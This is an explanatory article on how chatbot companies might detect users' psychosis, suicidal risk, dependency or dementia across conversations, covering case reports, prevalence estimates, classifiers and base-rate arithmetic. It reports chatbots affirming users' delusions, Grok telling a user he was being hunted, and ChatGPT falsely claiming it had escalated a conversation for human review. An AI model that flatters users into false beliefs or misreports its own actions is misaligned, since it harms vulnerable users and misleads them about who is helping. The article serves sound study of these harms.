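# When an AI developer should act on signs of a user's mental decline across conversations

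## What a chatbot company can see, and what it could do about it

The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok keep records of what people write to them, and some people write every day for months. A few of those people become mentally ill during that time, or more ill, and the records may show it. Mental decline here means a worsening over days to months in a user's mood, thinking, memory or grip on reality that shows in their conversations. Companies, courts and legislators disagree about when and how a company should act on such signs.

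Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper The Observer, describes one such user, Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England. He started using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to look for ways to earn money from home, and within days he was talking to it for hours at a time. His questions moved from websites and scratch cards to God and quantum mechanics. Grok agreed with whatever he proposed and added to it. By spring 2025 he believed the chatbot was alive. He stopped sleeping, talked erratically and saw lines of code in front of his eyes when he walked his dogs.

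His family called paramedics and took him to doctors and several emergency departments, but staff sent him home each time. Jim suspected the chatbot but could not explain this to anyone. His relatives did not suspect it, and encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. In April 2025 he damaged a neighbour's property, called the police and begged them to take him to jail. By the end of that day he was detained under the Mental Health Act, which lets doctors in England and Wales hold a psychiatric patient against their will. "Looking back now, I can see the decline," his partner Megan said. It took months for anyone to connect the episode with Grok. His doctors now believe that his long chatbot use brought on a psychotic episode. He had earlier diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, and a brief heroin addiction in his twenties, but he had never been psychotic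 or manic.

Jim still had his devices in the psychiatric facility. He told Grok he had been detained and asked what he could do, and it listed some options, including an appeal. Then he opened a new chat and asked questions that made no sense, which Grok treated as an intriguing puzzle. The message that explained them was in the earlier chat. Megan, who knew little about the chats, had seen Jim's sleeplessness. xAI had the chats but would have known about the sleeplessness only if he mentioned it. The company did not reply to The Observer's request for comment.

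### Kinds of decline

Suicidal thinking ranges from a vague wish not to wake up to a plan with a date. Companies have worked on it longer than on other signs of mental decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company already routinely tested its models on suicide and self-harm when it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025.

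Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions (fixed beliefs that survive contrary evidence) or hallucinations. Mania brings grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep, according to the health service Healthdirect, quoted by the Australian Psychological Society. The two can occur together, as they seem to have done in Jim. Newspapers often use the term "AI psychosis" for patients whose delusions centre on their dealings with a chatbot, but it is not a formal diagnosis (Armitage, 2025, *AI psychosis*). Some users think they have woken a conscious machine or made a great scientific discovery, and others think that the company behind the chatbot is watching them. Micky Small, a ChatGPT user in Los Angeles, went to a beach to meet a soulmate who never came (CBS News, *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*).

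Emotional reliance is harder to tell apart from ordinary enjoyment. OpenAI's test is whether a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rate dependency on a scale in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Mild dependency is habitual checking or some discomfort without the chatbot, and severe dependency means the user cannot get through a day without it. Most people who enjoy talking to a chatbot are nowhere near the severe end, so a company that treated enjoyment as a symptom would usually be wrong.

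Cognitive decline, such as early dementia, has received much less attention. A user might repeat a question the chatbot answered the day before, or lose track of a task that was easy a few months earlier. Chat logs could in principle record this quite well, but neither OpenAI's published categories nor Anthropic's scales include it. Dementia also usually develops over years, so a few months of conversation would show only part of the change.

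### Acute risk and gradual decline

An acute risk is a sign that a user may soon kill or injure themselves or someone else. Gradual decline is a worsening of the user's mental state without any statement of imminent harm. A single message can reveal an acute risk, but gradual decline often appears only when someone compares the user's current messages with ones from weeks earlier. A pattern visible only across several conversations is a longitudinal signal.

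Most existing safeguards suit acute risk. A helpline number helps a person who has just written about suicide but does little for someone like Jim, who was asking about Einstein's equations. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues describe a common path in which users begin with practical queries, come to trust the chatbot, move on to personal or philosophical subjects and then enter a loop of validation. Helplines respond to moments of crisis, according to the Pulitzer Center account, while this danger builds up in long conversations where nothing looks like a crisis. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short temporary notes that carry safety-relevant context from one chat to later ones, but these cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*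 (2026).

Gradual decline can turn acute, sometimes quickly. Adam Hourican, a 50-year-old father from Northern Ireland with no history of psychosis, talked for several weeks with a Grok character named Ani. Futurism, citing the BBC, reports that the chatbot told him people hired by xAI were coming to kill him, and that he became convinced he had to arm himself with a hammer. A system that checked only for threats of violence might have found nothing until the last evening. But a company would be wrong to treat every odd belief as an early sign of a crisis, because many people hold strange beliefs for years without endangering anyone.

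### What the company holds, and what it lacks

A chatbot company's main record is the log, the text of what the user and the chatbot wrote. Logs can be very revealing after the event. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins) describes how Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reacted to the long conversation in which ChatGPT had helped to persuade Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. But Adler already knew how the story ended and had only one user to read about. Companies, including Anthropic, also keep logs only for a limited period, which restricts any comparison over time.

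Many chatbots also have a memory feature that stores details about a user and brings them into later conversations. It is usually meant to make replies more personal, but a stored detail such as a bereavement or a lost job could also help explain a change in mood.

A company can also see the outputs of classifiers, which are models that assign a message, conversation or account to a category such as "possible self-harm". A flag marks something that a classifier has identified as needing attention. In research by Anthropic, a small model first set aside conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each scale. The research examined anonymised patterns, and nobody used it to contact users. Anthropic says that the safeguards it has in operation work mainly on individual exchanges and may therefore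 miss patterns that emerge over time.

Companies also measure hours of use, which are easy to track and give some indication of risk. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more, and some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous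 enough. Long hours can also have a harmless explanation, such as a novelist working to a deadline.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them did give lower ratings. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear from few of the users who have adopted false beliefs.

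A company can store a user's conversations without anyone there having read them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes workers who read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Safety review is a separate job, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team doing it is tiny and cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

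The company has no diagnosis and cannot examine anyone. It knows only what the user tells it about their life offline, so it may not learn that a user has stopped eating or already sees a psychiatrist every week. It often cannot tell whether a dark passage is a confession or a scene from a novel. In many cases it has not verified who the user is, and even their age may be an estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that ChatGPT moves people into its version for teenagers if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. If two people share an account, a sudden change in tone may only mean that the other person is typing.

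### How many users show signs

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of trouble in a given week. The head counts below are OpenAI's percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
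| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several kinds of signs, so the rows overlap and the head counts do not add up to a total. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect, that small differences in method can change the numbers considerably, and that later estimates may not be comparable. Its system cannot find a useful share of the real cases without raising some false alarms. The company compared this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

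These figures are also limited because they cover people who showed signs in one week, whether or not they were worse than a month before. They may include someone with a stable, long-standing delusion but probably leave out someone who is growing hopeless and has not mentioned suicide, since OpenAI did not give depression its own category.

The psychosis figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude, because nobody outside the company can check it. The eight members of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI did not know how the company had reached the number, according to the Pulitzer Center. One of them, speaking anonymously, called parts of the matter "opaque". OpenAI had said it used detailed written guides reviewed by outside clinicians, but it had not disclosed how it defined AI-associated delusions or detected them.

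OpenAI seems not to have published a newer estimate. The most recent similar work from a developer is Anthropic's, which covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 conversation in 300, severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200, and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500. They also found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in about 1 in 1,300, meaning that Claude's replies confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied invented information. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count people, because one distressed person who opens ten chats can appear ten times in Anthropic's data. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not measure decline from one conversation to the next.

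Hospital records give a much smaller number. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?"), summarises a study in JAMA Psychiatry of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. The researchers searched the records for mentions of AI and read those of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 people, or 0.013% of all the patients. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that were already there. The true number may well be higher, because a record mentions chatbots only if somebody raised the subject, and in Jim's case nobody did for months. The hospital figure does not refute OpenAI's higher one, because the researchers counted only patients whose psychotic symptoms a chatbot had worsened, whereas OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness from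 any cause.

### The possible responses

A company that sees signs of decline has roughly six options, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. No action: the chatbot answers as it would answer anyone.
2. A changed reply: the chatbot stops affirming a false belief, for instance, or withholds a dangerous detail.
3. A suggestion to seek help: the reply points the user to a helpline, a doctor or a friend.
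4. Human review: the automatic system passes the case to trained staff, who read the relevant conversation.
5. An alert to a contact or parent: the company notifies a relative or friend, such as the trusted contact whom adults can name in advance under OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).
6. A report to police or emergency services: the company gives the user's details to people who can come to the door, the step at issue after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

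The order follows how far information travels from the user and how much say the user keeps. Not everyone would rank the steps this way. Some people would mind a stranger reading their chats more than a message to their sister. A user may also never notice a human review, while a badly timed helpline number is obvious and can feel like a dismissal. The steps also differ in what the company needs to know. It can change a reply without learning who the user is, but it needs a name and contact details to alert a relative, and an address to send an ambulance.

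## How signs are connected from one conversation to the next

To notice that a user's mental state is getting worse, a company usually has to start with single messages. A classifier scores each message, and the system combines the scores first across a conversation and then across all the conversations on the user's account. Gradual decline shows up mainly at the account level, which companies seem to have published the least about.

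### Scoring single messages

The company chooses a cutoff, and the classifier flags any message that scores above it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a similar system to study the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and showed signs of delusional thinking. A language model read each message together with the three before it and scored it from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a description, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. The researchers set the cutoff at seven for most descriptions and at nine for messages about harm. A higher cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

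This method works best on explicit statements. One person in the logs wrote, "I don't want to be here anymore. I feel too sad", which shows that something is wrong even without that person's history. The method can miss people who use euphemisms for suicide. It can also mistake role-play for a sincere statement, a problem Moore and colleagues still had after many rounds of revision. Delusions are even harder to detect. Some people in the logs had theories about faster-than-light travel, but a single message on that subject could also come from a physics student.

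### Combining scores over a conversation

A system can combine message scores by taking the highest one or by counting flagged messages. The highest score detects a single alarming message in a long chat about something else, while a count detects persistent, low-level distress. Neither method considers the order of messages, so a conversation that starts badly and ends well looks the same as one that starts well and ends badly.

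A running score takes the order of messages into account, because it rises with each worrying message and can fall again. *Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (2026) tests one, called DelusionScore, on simulated users built from real people's Reddit posts. The score climbed as the conversations went on, by an average of 233% over a control group. It climbed much less when the researchers gave the chatbot the current score to consider in its replies. Real people may respond differently from simulated users.

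In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a more elaborate model to about 390,000 messages from 19 people, apparently the same group. They first labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with each turn. Roughly, a delusional message from *n* turns ago adds β × e^(−λn) to the log-odds that a new message is delusional too, where β is the strength of the influence and λ is the speed at which it fades. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The contributions add up, so several delusional messages close together have a larger combined effect than scattered ones, whose influence fades between messages.

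The researchers estimated these values separately for each direction of influence:

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own delusional replies had the largest average effect, roughly tripling the odds of another. Once the chatbot had endorsed an idea, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written. A version of the statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much worse, which is some evidence that users were not simply becoming more delusional on their own. This isn't proof,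 because something the model did not measure, such as a week without sleep, could have affected the users' messages. An experiment would settle the question, but it would require deliberately making people delusional.

If these results hold more widely, a company should monitor the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. In these logs, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users'. A company can also act on a series of bad replies from its chatbot without first deciding whether the user is ill.

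Some of the conversations began as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief. A system that classified a chat as fiction at the start and never rechecked would miss the change. Moore and colleagues also found pseudoscientific theories in nine of the 19 logs, talk of sentient AI in nine, rituals in six and a feeling of being watched in three. After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. But all 19 people had reported harm, and the researchers had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. They warn that their categories describe these cases and cannot be used to distinguish delusional logs from ordinary ones.

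### From conversations to an account

Even a good system that reviews each conversation separately captures only fragments of what is happening to a person. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each, and the median conversation had only 14 messages. Some signs appear only when conversations are compared. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new chat after another. A computer can easily find repeated text, but plenty of people paste the same instructions into every chat for ordinary reasons, so repetition alone is weak evidence of decline.

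The changes can also take months. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Where the reports gave a figure, the median duration was 12 months for chatbot use and 4 months for symptoms. These are unverified accounts from people who chose to report harm, so other cases may be quite different. Still, a system that compared only the last two weeks of messages would probably miss much of the change in cases like these.

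Relatives and friends were also more likely than users, by about 38 percentage points, to report a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised that they were ill. This may be partly because relatives report the more severe cases, but it is another reason not to wait for users to complain.

A company could combine signs from different conversations in at least three ways. The easiest is to count flags per week, but someone who talks to a chatbot all day will collect more flags than someone in the same state who writes once a week.

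Another way is to compare users with their own past. A system might take the number of messages a user sent after midnight this week, subtract that user's usual number, and divide by how much the number normally varies. A large result would mean the week was unusual for that user. This method would not flag a man who has held the same odd belief for ten years, but it might flag a woman who normally writes two lines and starts writing pages at four in the morning. It needs a period of good health for comparison, though, and Jim was talking to Grok for hours at a time within days of starting. It can also miss a very slow decline, because the user's usual level shifts along with it.

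The third way is to have a language model write a short summary of what happened and pass it on to later conversations. A summary can include details that a number can't, such as that a user has lost a job and has been giving away possessions. But any mistake in the summary will also be passed on.

Connecting signs across conversations does not necessarily require a company to store every conversation in full. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system for business customers that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining the customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. A signal for slow mental decline would probably be harder to define than one for misuse.

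### OpenAI's safety summaries

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 are the most developed public example of written summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and they are meant to record only facts that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the ordinary memory feature and are not meant to personalise replies.

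Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when the system should write a summary, how much of the earlier context is relevant and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. This is meant to let ChatGPT recognise when a request that looks harmless on its own is worrying because of what the user wrote in another chat. ChatGPT can then calm the conversation down, withhold details or suggest something safer.

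OpenAI tested the feature on difficult conversations it had written to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, the gains were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

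These gains are large, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders cannot work out how many cases ChatGPT still misses. If the 39% is a relative gain and ChatGPT responded safely in 40 of 100 test conversations before the change, it would now do so in about 56 and fail in 44. If it started at 70, it would now fail in only about three. On that assumption, ChatGPT must have failed at least 28% of these suicide and self-harm tests before the change, because a 39% gain on a starting rate above 72% would exceed 100%. The tests were deliberately hard, and the failure rate in everyday use may be much lower.

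The average factuality score of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a trivial error, or that most are perfect and a few are badly wrong. Attributing a fictional character's plans to the novelist would be a serious error, because ChatGPT might then treat the novelist as dangerous for as long as the summary lasted.

The summaries cover only acute risk, so they leave out mania, delusions, emotional dependence and dementia unless the user also shows signs of self-harm or of harming someone else. If xAI had used a similar system in Jim's case, it would have had no clear reason to carry his message about being detained into the next chat, because being detained is not in itself a threat to anyone. OpenAI has said it might use similar methods for biology and cyber safety in future, but it has not mentioned other kinds of mental decline.

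### Flags that led to nothing

Connecting signs across conversations does little good unless the developer acts on them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%, so a 90% cutoff would have kept only 6% of the flags. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline", and that by March he was using it for nearly four hours a day.

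If these allegations are true, a weekly count of flags would have shown his decline much better than the score of any single item. The last image he uploaded, on the day he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, though the weekly number of flags had by then been rising for months.

The number of flagged messages needs careful reading, because it can rise just because a person writes more. Adam's parents say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If so, the share of his messages that the system flagged may hardly have changed, and a system that tracked only the share could have missed his decline. For suicide risk, the count is probably the better measure, because twenty messages a week about self-harm are alarming however much else a person writes.

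OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

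Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a chatbot can suggest help 100 times, each time in answer to a single message, without any part of the system responding to the repetition. The scores may also have gone unread by anyone at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

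Allan Brooks's case involved delusions, and he raised the alarm himself. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the log of more than a million words with Brooks's permission and applied some of OpenAI's classifiers to parts of it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published these classifiers in March 2025, about two months before Brooks's episode, but OpenAI had not committed to using them, according to the TechCrunch article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, as Futurism reports.

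The classifiers clearly detected something wrong with ChatGPT's replies to Brooks, but they might not have distinguished him from other users. They score the chatbot's behaviour, and ChatGPT was flattering a great many people that spring. Finding out whether his chats stood out would require running the same classifiers on ordinary users' chats from the same weeks.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked about progress a few hours later, it said the conversation had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. A false assurance like this can harm users, who may stop looking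 for help if they believe someone is already dealing with the problem.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" on him. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm and received a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt got no further. A written report from the user is about the clearest sign a company could get, and finding it doesn't require a classifier. A company that wants to connect signs over time should therefore link support requests, as well as chats, to the user's account.

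### Signs of cognitive decline

Early dementia is in some ways the condition best suited to comparing users with their own past, because it develops slowly and affects memory, attention and language. *Explainable cognitive decline detection in free dialogues with a Machine Learning approach* (2024) describes language as an inexpensive, non-invasive marker of cognitive decline, and proposes assessing people through regular, enjoyable conversations with a chatbot. Ordinary cognitive tests are expensive to repeat because someone has to give them.

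There is little evidence that connecting signs across conversations would work on ordinary chats. The study closest in design, *Cog-TiPRO* (2025), collected the commands that 15 older adults gave to voice assistants at home over 18 months. It notes that earlier methods often compared different people at one point in time, whereas detecting gradual decline requires comparing the same person over time. But the sample is very small, and voice commands are usually much shorter than chatbot messages.

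*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026) uses chatbot interviews in which older adults answer open-ended questions. The researchers looked for signs of *perceived* decline and explicitly did not present the system as a detector of mild cognitive impairment, the condition that often comes before dementia. Everyone in the interviews gets the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare than ordinary conversations, where people bring up different topics.

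No one seems to have tested whether a company could detect dementia from months of ordinary chatbot conversations. A user may repeat a question because they forgot the answer or because they didn't like it. Spelling correction hides some errors, and a user who has begun to struggle with writing may ask the chatbot to do it for them, so the text could improve while the person gets worse. Tiredness, a new medicine or writing in a second language can also produce changes similar to those caused by dementia. A company that saw such a pattern would have reason to think something had changed, but little reason to think it was dementia.

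### Gaps in the record

All of these methods rely on one account holding one person's conversations. Temporary chats are the simplest exception. In ChatGPT, they stay out of the user's history and do not create or update memories, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The company could therefore check a temporary chat for acute risk soon afterward, but it would no longer have the text for a comparison over several months. OpenAI did not mention temporary chats when it announced safety summaries. People may well use temporary chats for the subjects they find most shameful, and the permanent record would then make their mental health look better than it is.

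A second account splits a user's history in two. The signs in each half may look mild, and neither half shows the user's total time on the chatbot. The company could try to link the accounts through a phone number, payment card or device, but some people open a second account to keep parts of their life separate. Moving to a competitor's chatbot has a similar effect, since the new company starts with no history of the user.

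Shared accounts cause the opposite problem by combining different people's messages. If a couple use one account, one partner's recipe questions may make the weekly average look normal even as the other's messages become more hopeless. A summary of one person's messages can also be applied to another. A mother who asks about the safe dose of a medicine might get a guarded reply because of something her son wrote the night before, and the reply could reveal to her that he had written it.

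## How often an automated judgement of risk is right

A company that has linked a user's messages correctly still has to know how far to trust the resulting flag. As in OpenAI's comparison with testing for a rare disease, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags when few users have the condition.

### A worked example

Sensitivity is the share of cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all users who have the condition or risk. These three numbers determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged users who are cases. A company deciding what to do about a flag mainly needs this number.

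OpenAI reports that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. The following example assumes a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which are illustrative figures and do not describe any real product. It would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 users and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. With 800 million weekly users, it would produce about 9 million flags a week, and about 8 million of them would be wrong.

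The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The table applies the same illustrative classifier to a million users at different base rates.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.15% (OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent) | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
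| 0.07% (OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania) | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.001%, or 1 user in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The number of true cases falls from row to row, but the number of false flags hardly changes because almost everyone is a non-case. In the last row, fewer than 1 flag in 1,000 is right. That row is realistic for a company trying to predict deaths. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a suicide rate of 0.01% a year for the general population, or about 1 person in 100,000 over five weeks.

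At a base rate of 0.15%, half the flags would be right only if specificity rose to about 99.87% with no loss of sensitivity. Raising the cutoff alone could not achieve this, because it would also lower sensitivity.

### Checking every week

A chatbot company can check its users repeatedly, which gives errors more chances to occur. If the classifier had a 1% chance of falsely flagging a healthy user each week, and its errors were independent from week to week, it would falsely flag about 41% of healthy users at least once in a year (1 − 0.99^52).

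The company could wait for two flagged weeks in a row before acting. Under the same assumption, only about 0.5% of healthy users would meet that condition in a year. The rule would also catch fewer true cases, 81% over a given pair of weeks instead of 90% in a single week. But a much larger share of the flags would be right, about 92% if the base rate is 0.15% and unwell users stay unwell for both weeks.

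Real errors are not independent. A crime novelist whose murder scenes set off the classifier in March will probably set it off again in April. In the extreme case, the same 9,985 people are falsely flagged every week. Only about 1% of healthy users would then ever be falsely flagged, but the two-week rule wouldn't remove any of them. Real errors probably fall between independence and this extreme. If a wrongly flagged user had a 50% chance of another false flag the next week, about 20% of double flags would be right, which is better than 12% but far below 92%.

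Misses repeat too, because a classifier that fails to recognise someone's euphemism for suicide will probably fail again the next time they use it. A year of checks may therefore add little. The two-week rule also delays any response by at least a week, which may be acceptable when someone is declining gradually, but not when they have just described a plan to kill themselves.

Counting the same person more than once can also distort measures of accuracy. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found 49 model developments and tests whose data could include several visits by the same patient. About half reported their sample size only in visits, and one death could count twice if it came soon enough after two visits. A company that evaluates its own classifier should therefore count people as well as weekly flags.

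### Stated distress and future acts

Current chatbots are very good at recognising a plain statement of suicidal thoughts. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation opened with a disclosure, ranging from a wish never to wake up to an intention to die that day. In 99.7% of them, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help. But every simulated user was suicidal, so the test could not show how often the chatbots raise false alarms about users who are not.

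Indirect statements of suicide risk are harder to judge. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which chatbots responded inappropriately to implicit signs of suicide risk at least 20% of the time. In another study, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Chatbots also had trouble when the warning signs were spread over several messages. The reviewers, who work at the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found almost no research on how well consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in real conversations as they happen.

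Predicting whether a user will attempt suicide is much harder than detecting distress the user has stated. Stated distress is in the text, so a second reader can check the classifier's label against it. A later suicide attempt depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as an argument or a friend's phone call. The company also rarely learns what happened afterwards, so it has few outcomes it can use to correct the classifier.

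A classifier could detect every statement of suicidal intent and still be poor at predicting suicide. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At a suicide rate of 0.01% a year, about two of those million users would die by suicide in that week. Even if both had written about their intentions, a classifier that found every such statement and made no errors would flag about 750 people for each death. The other flags would be wrong as forecasts of a death that week, but they would still correctly identify people who had said something serious. Before a company passes a flag to anyone, it needs to decide whether it is reporting what the user said or predicting a suicide.

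### Predicting suicide

Researchers have tried to predict suicide for decades, mostly from surveys and health records. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over the period. Few studies had examined risk factors in combination, so Franklin and colleagues recommended shifting to machine learning, which can weigh many factors at once.

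*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 early models tested on more than 14 million people. Most had high overall accuracy, but most also had a positive predictive value of 1% or less for death by suicide, meaning that at most 1 in 100 of the people they flagged died that way. A model can score well overall largely by being right about people who do not die by suicide.

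Spittal and colleagues examined 53 newer studies, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed a group of patients over time, the models identified about 45% of suicides and correctly classified 95% of patients who did not die by suicide. The models identified as many as 82% of cases only in studies of self-harm that compared selected cases with selected controls, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome, was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. The researchers concluded that the models were no better than older questionnaires and not accurate enough for screening or deciding who gets treatment.

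The classifier in the worked example performs much better than those in the review. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a case. The example classifier has a ratio of 90, while the pooled ratios in the review were between 6.5 and 9.9. Spittal and colleagues calculated that, with a ratio of 10, a flag for suicide within a year would be right 0.1% of the time in the general population and 17% of the time among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm. A chatbot company's users are much more like the general population than like these patients.

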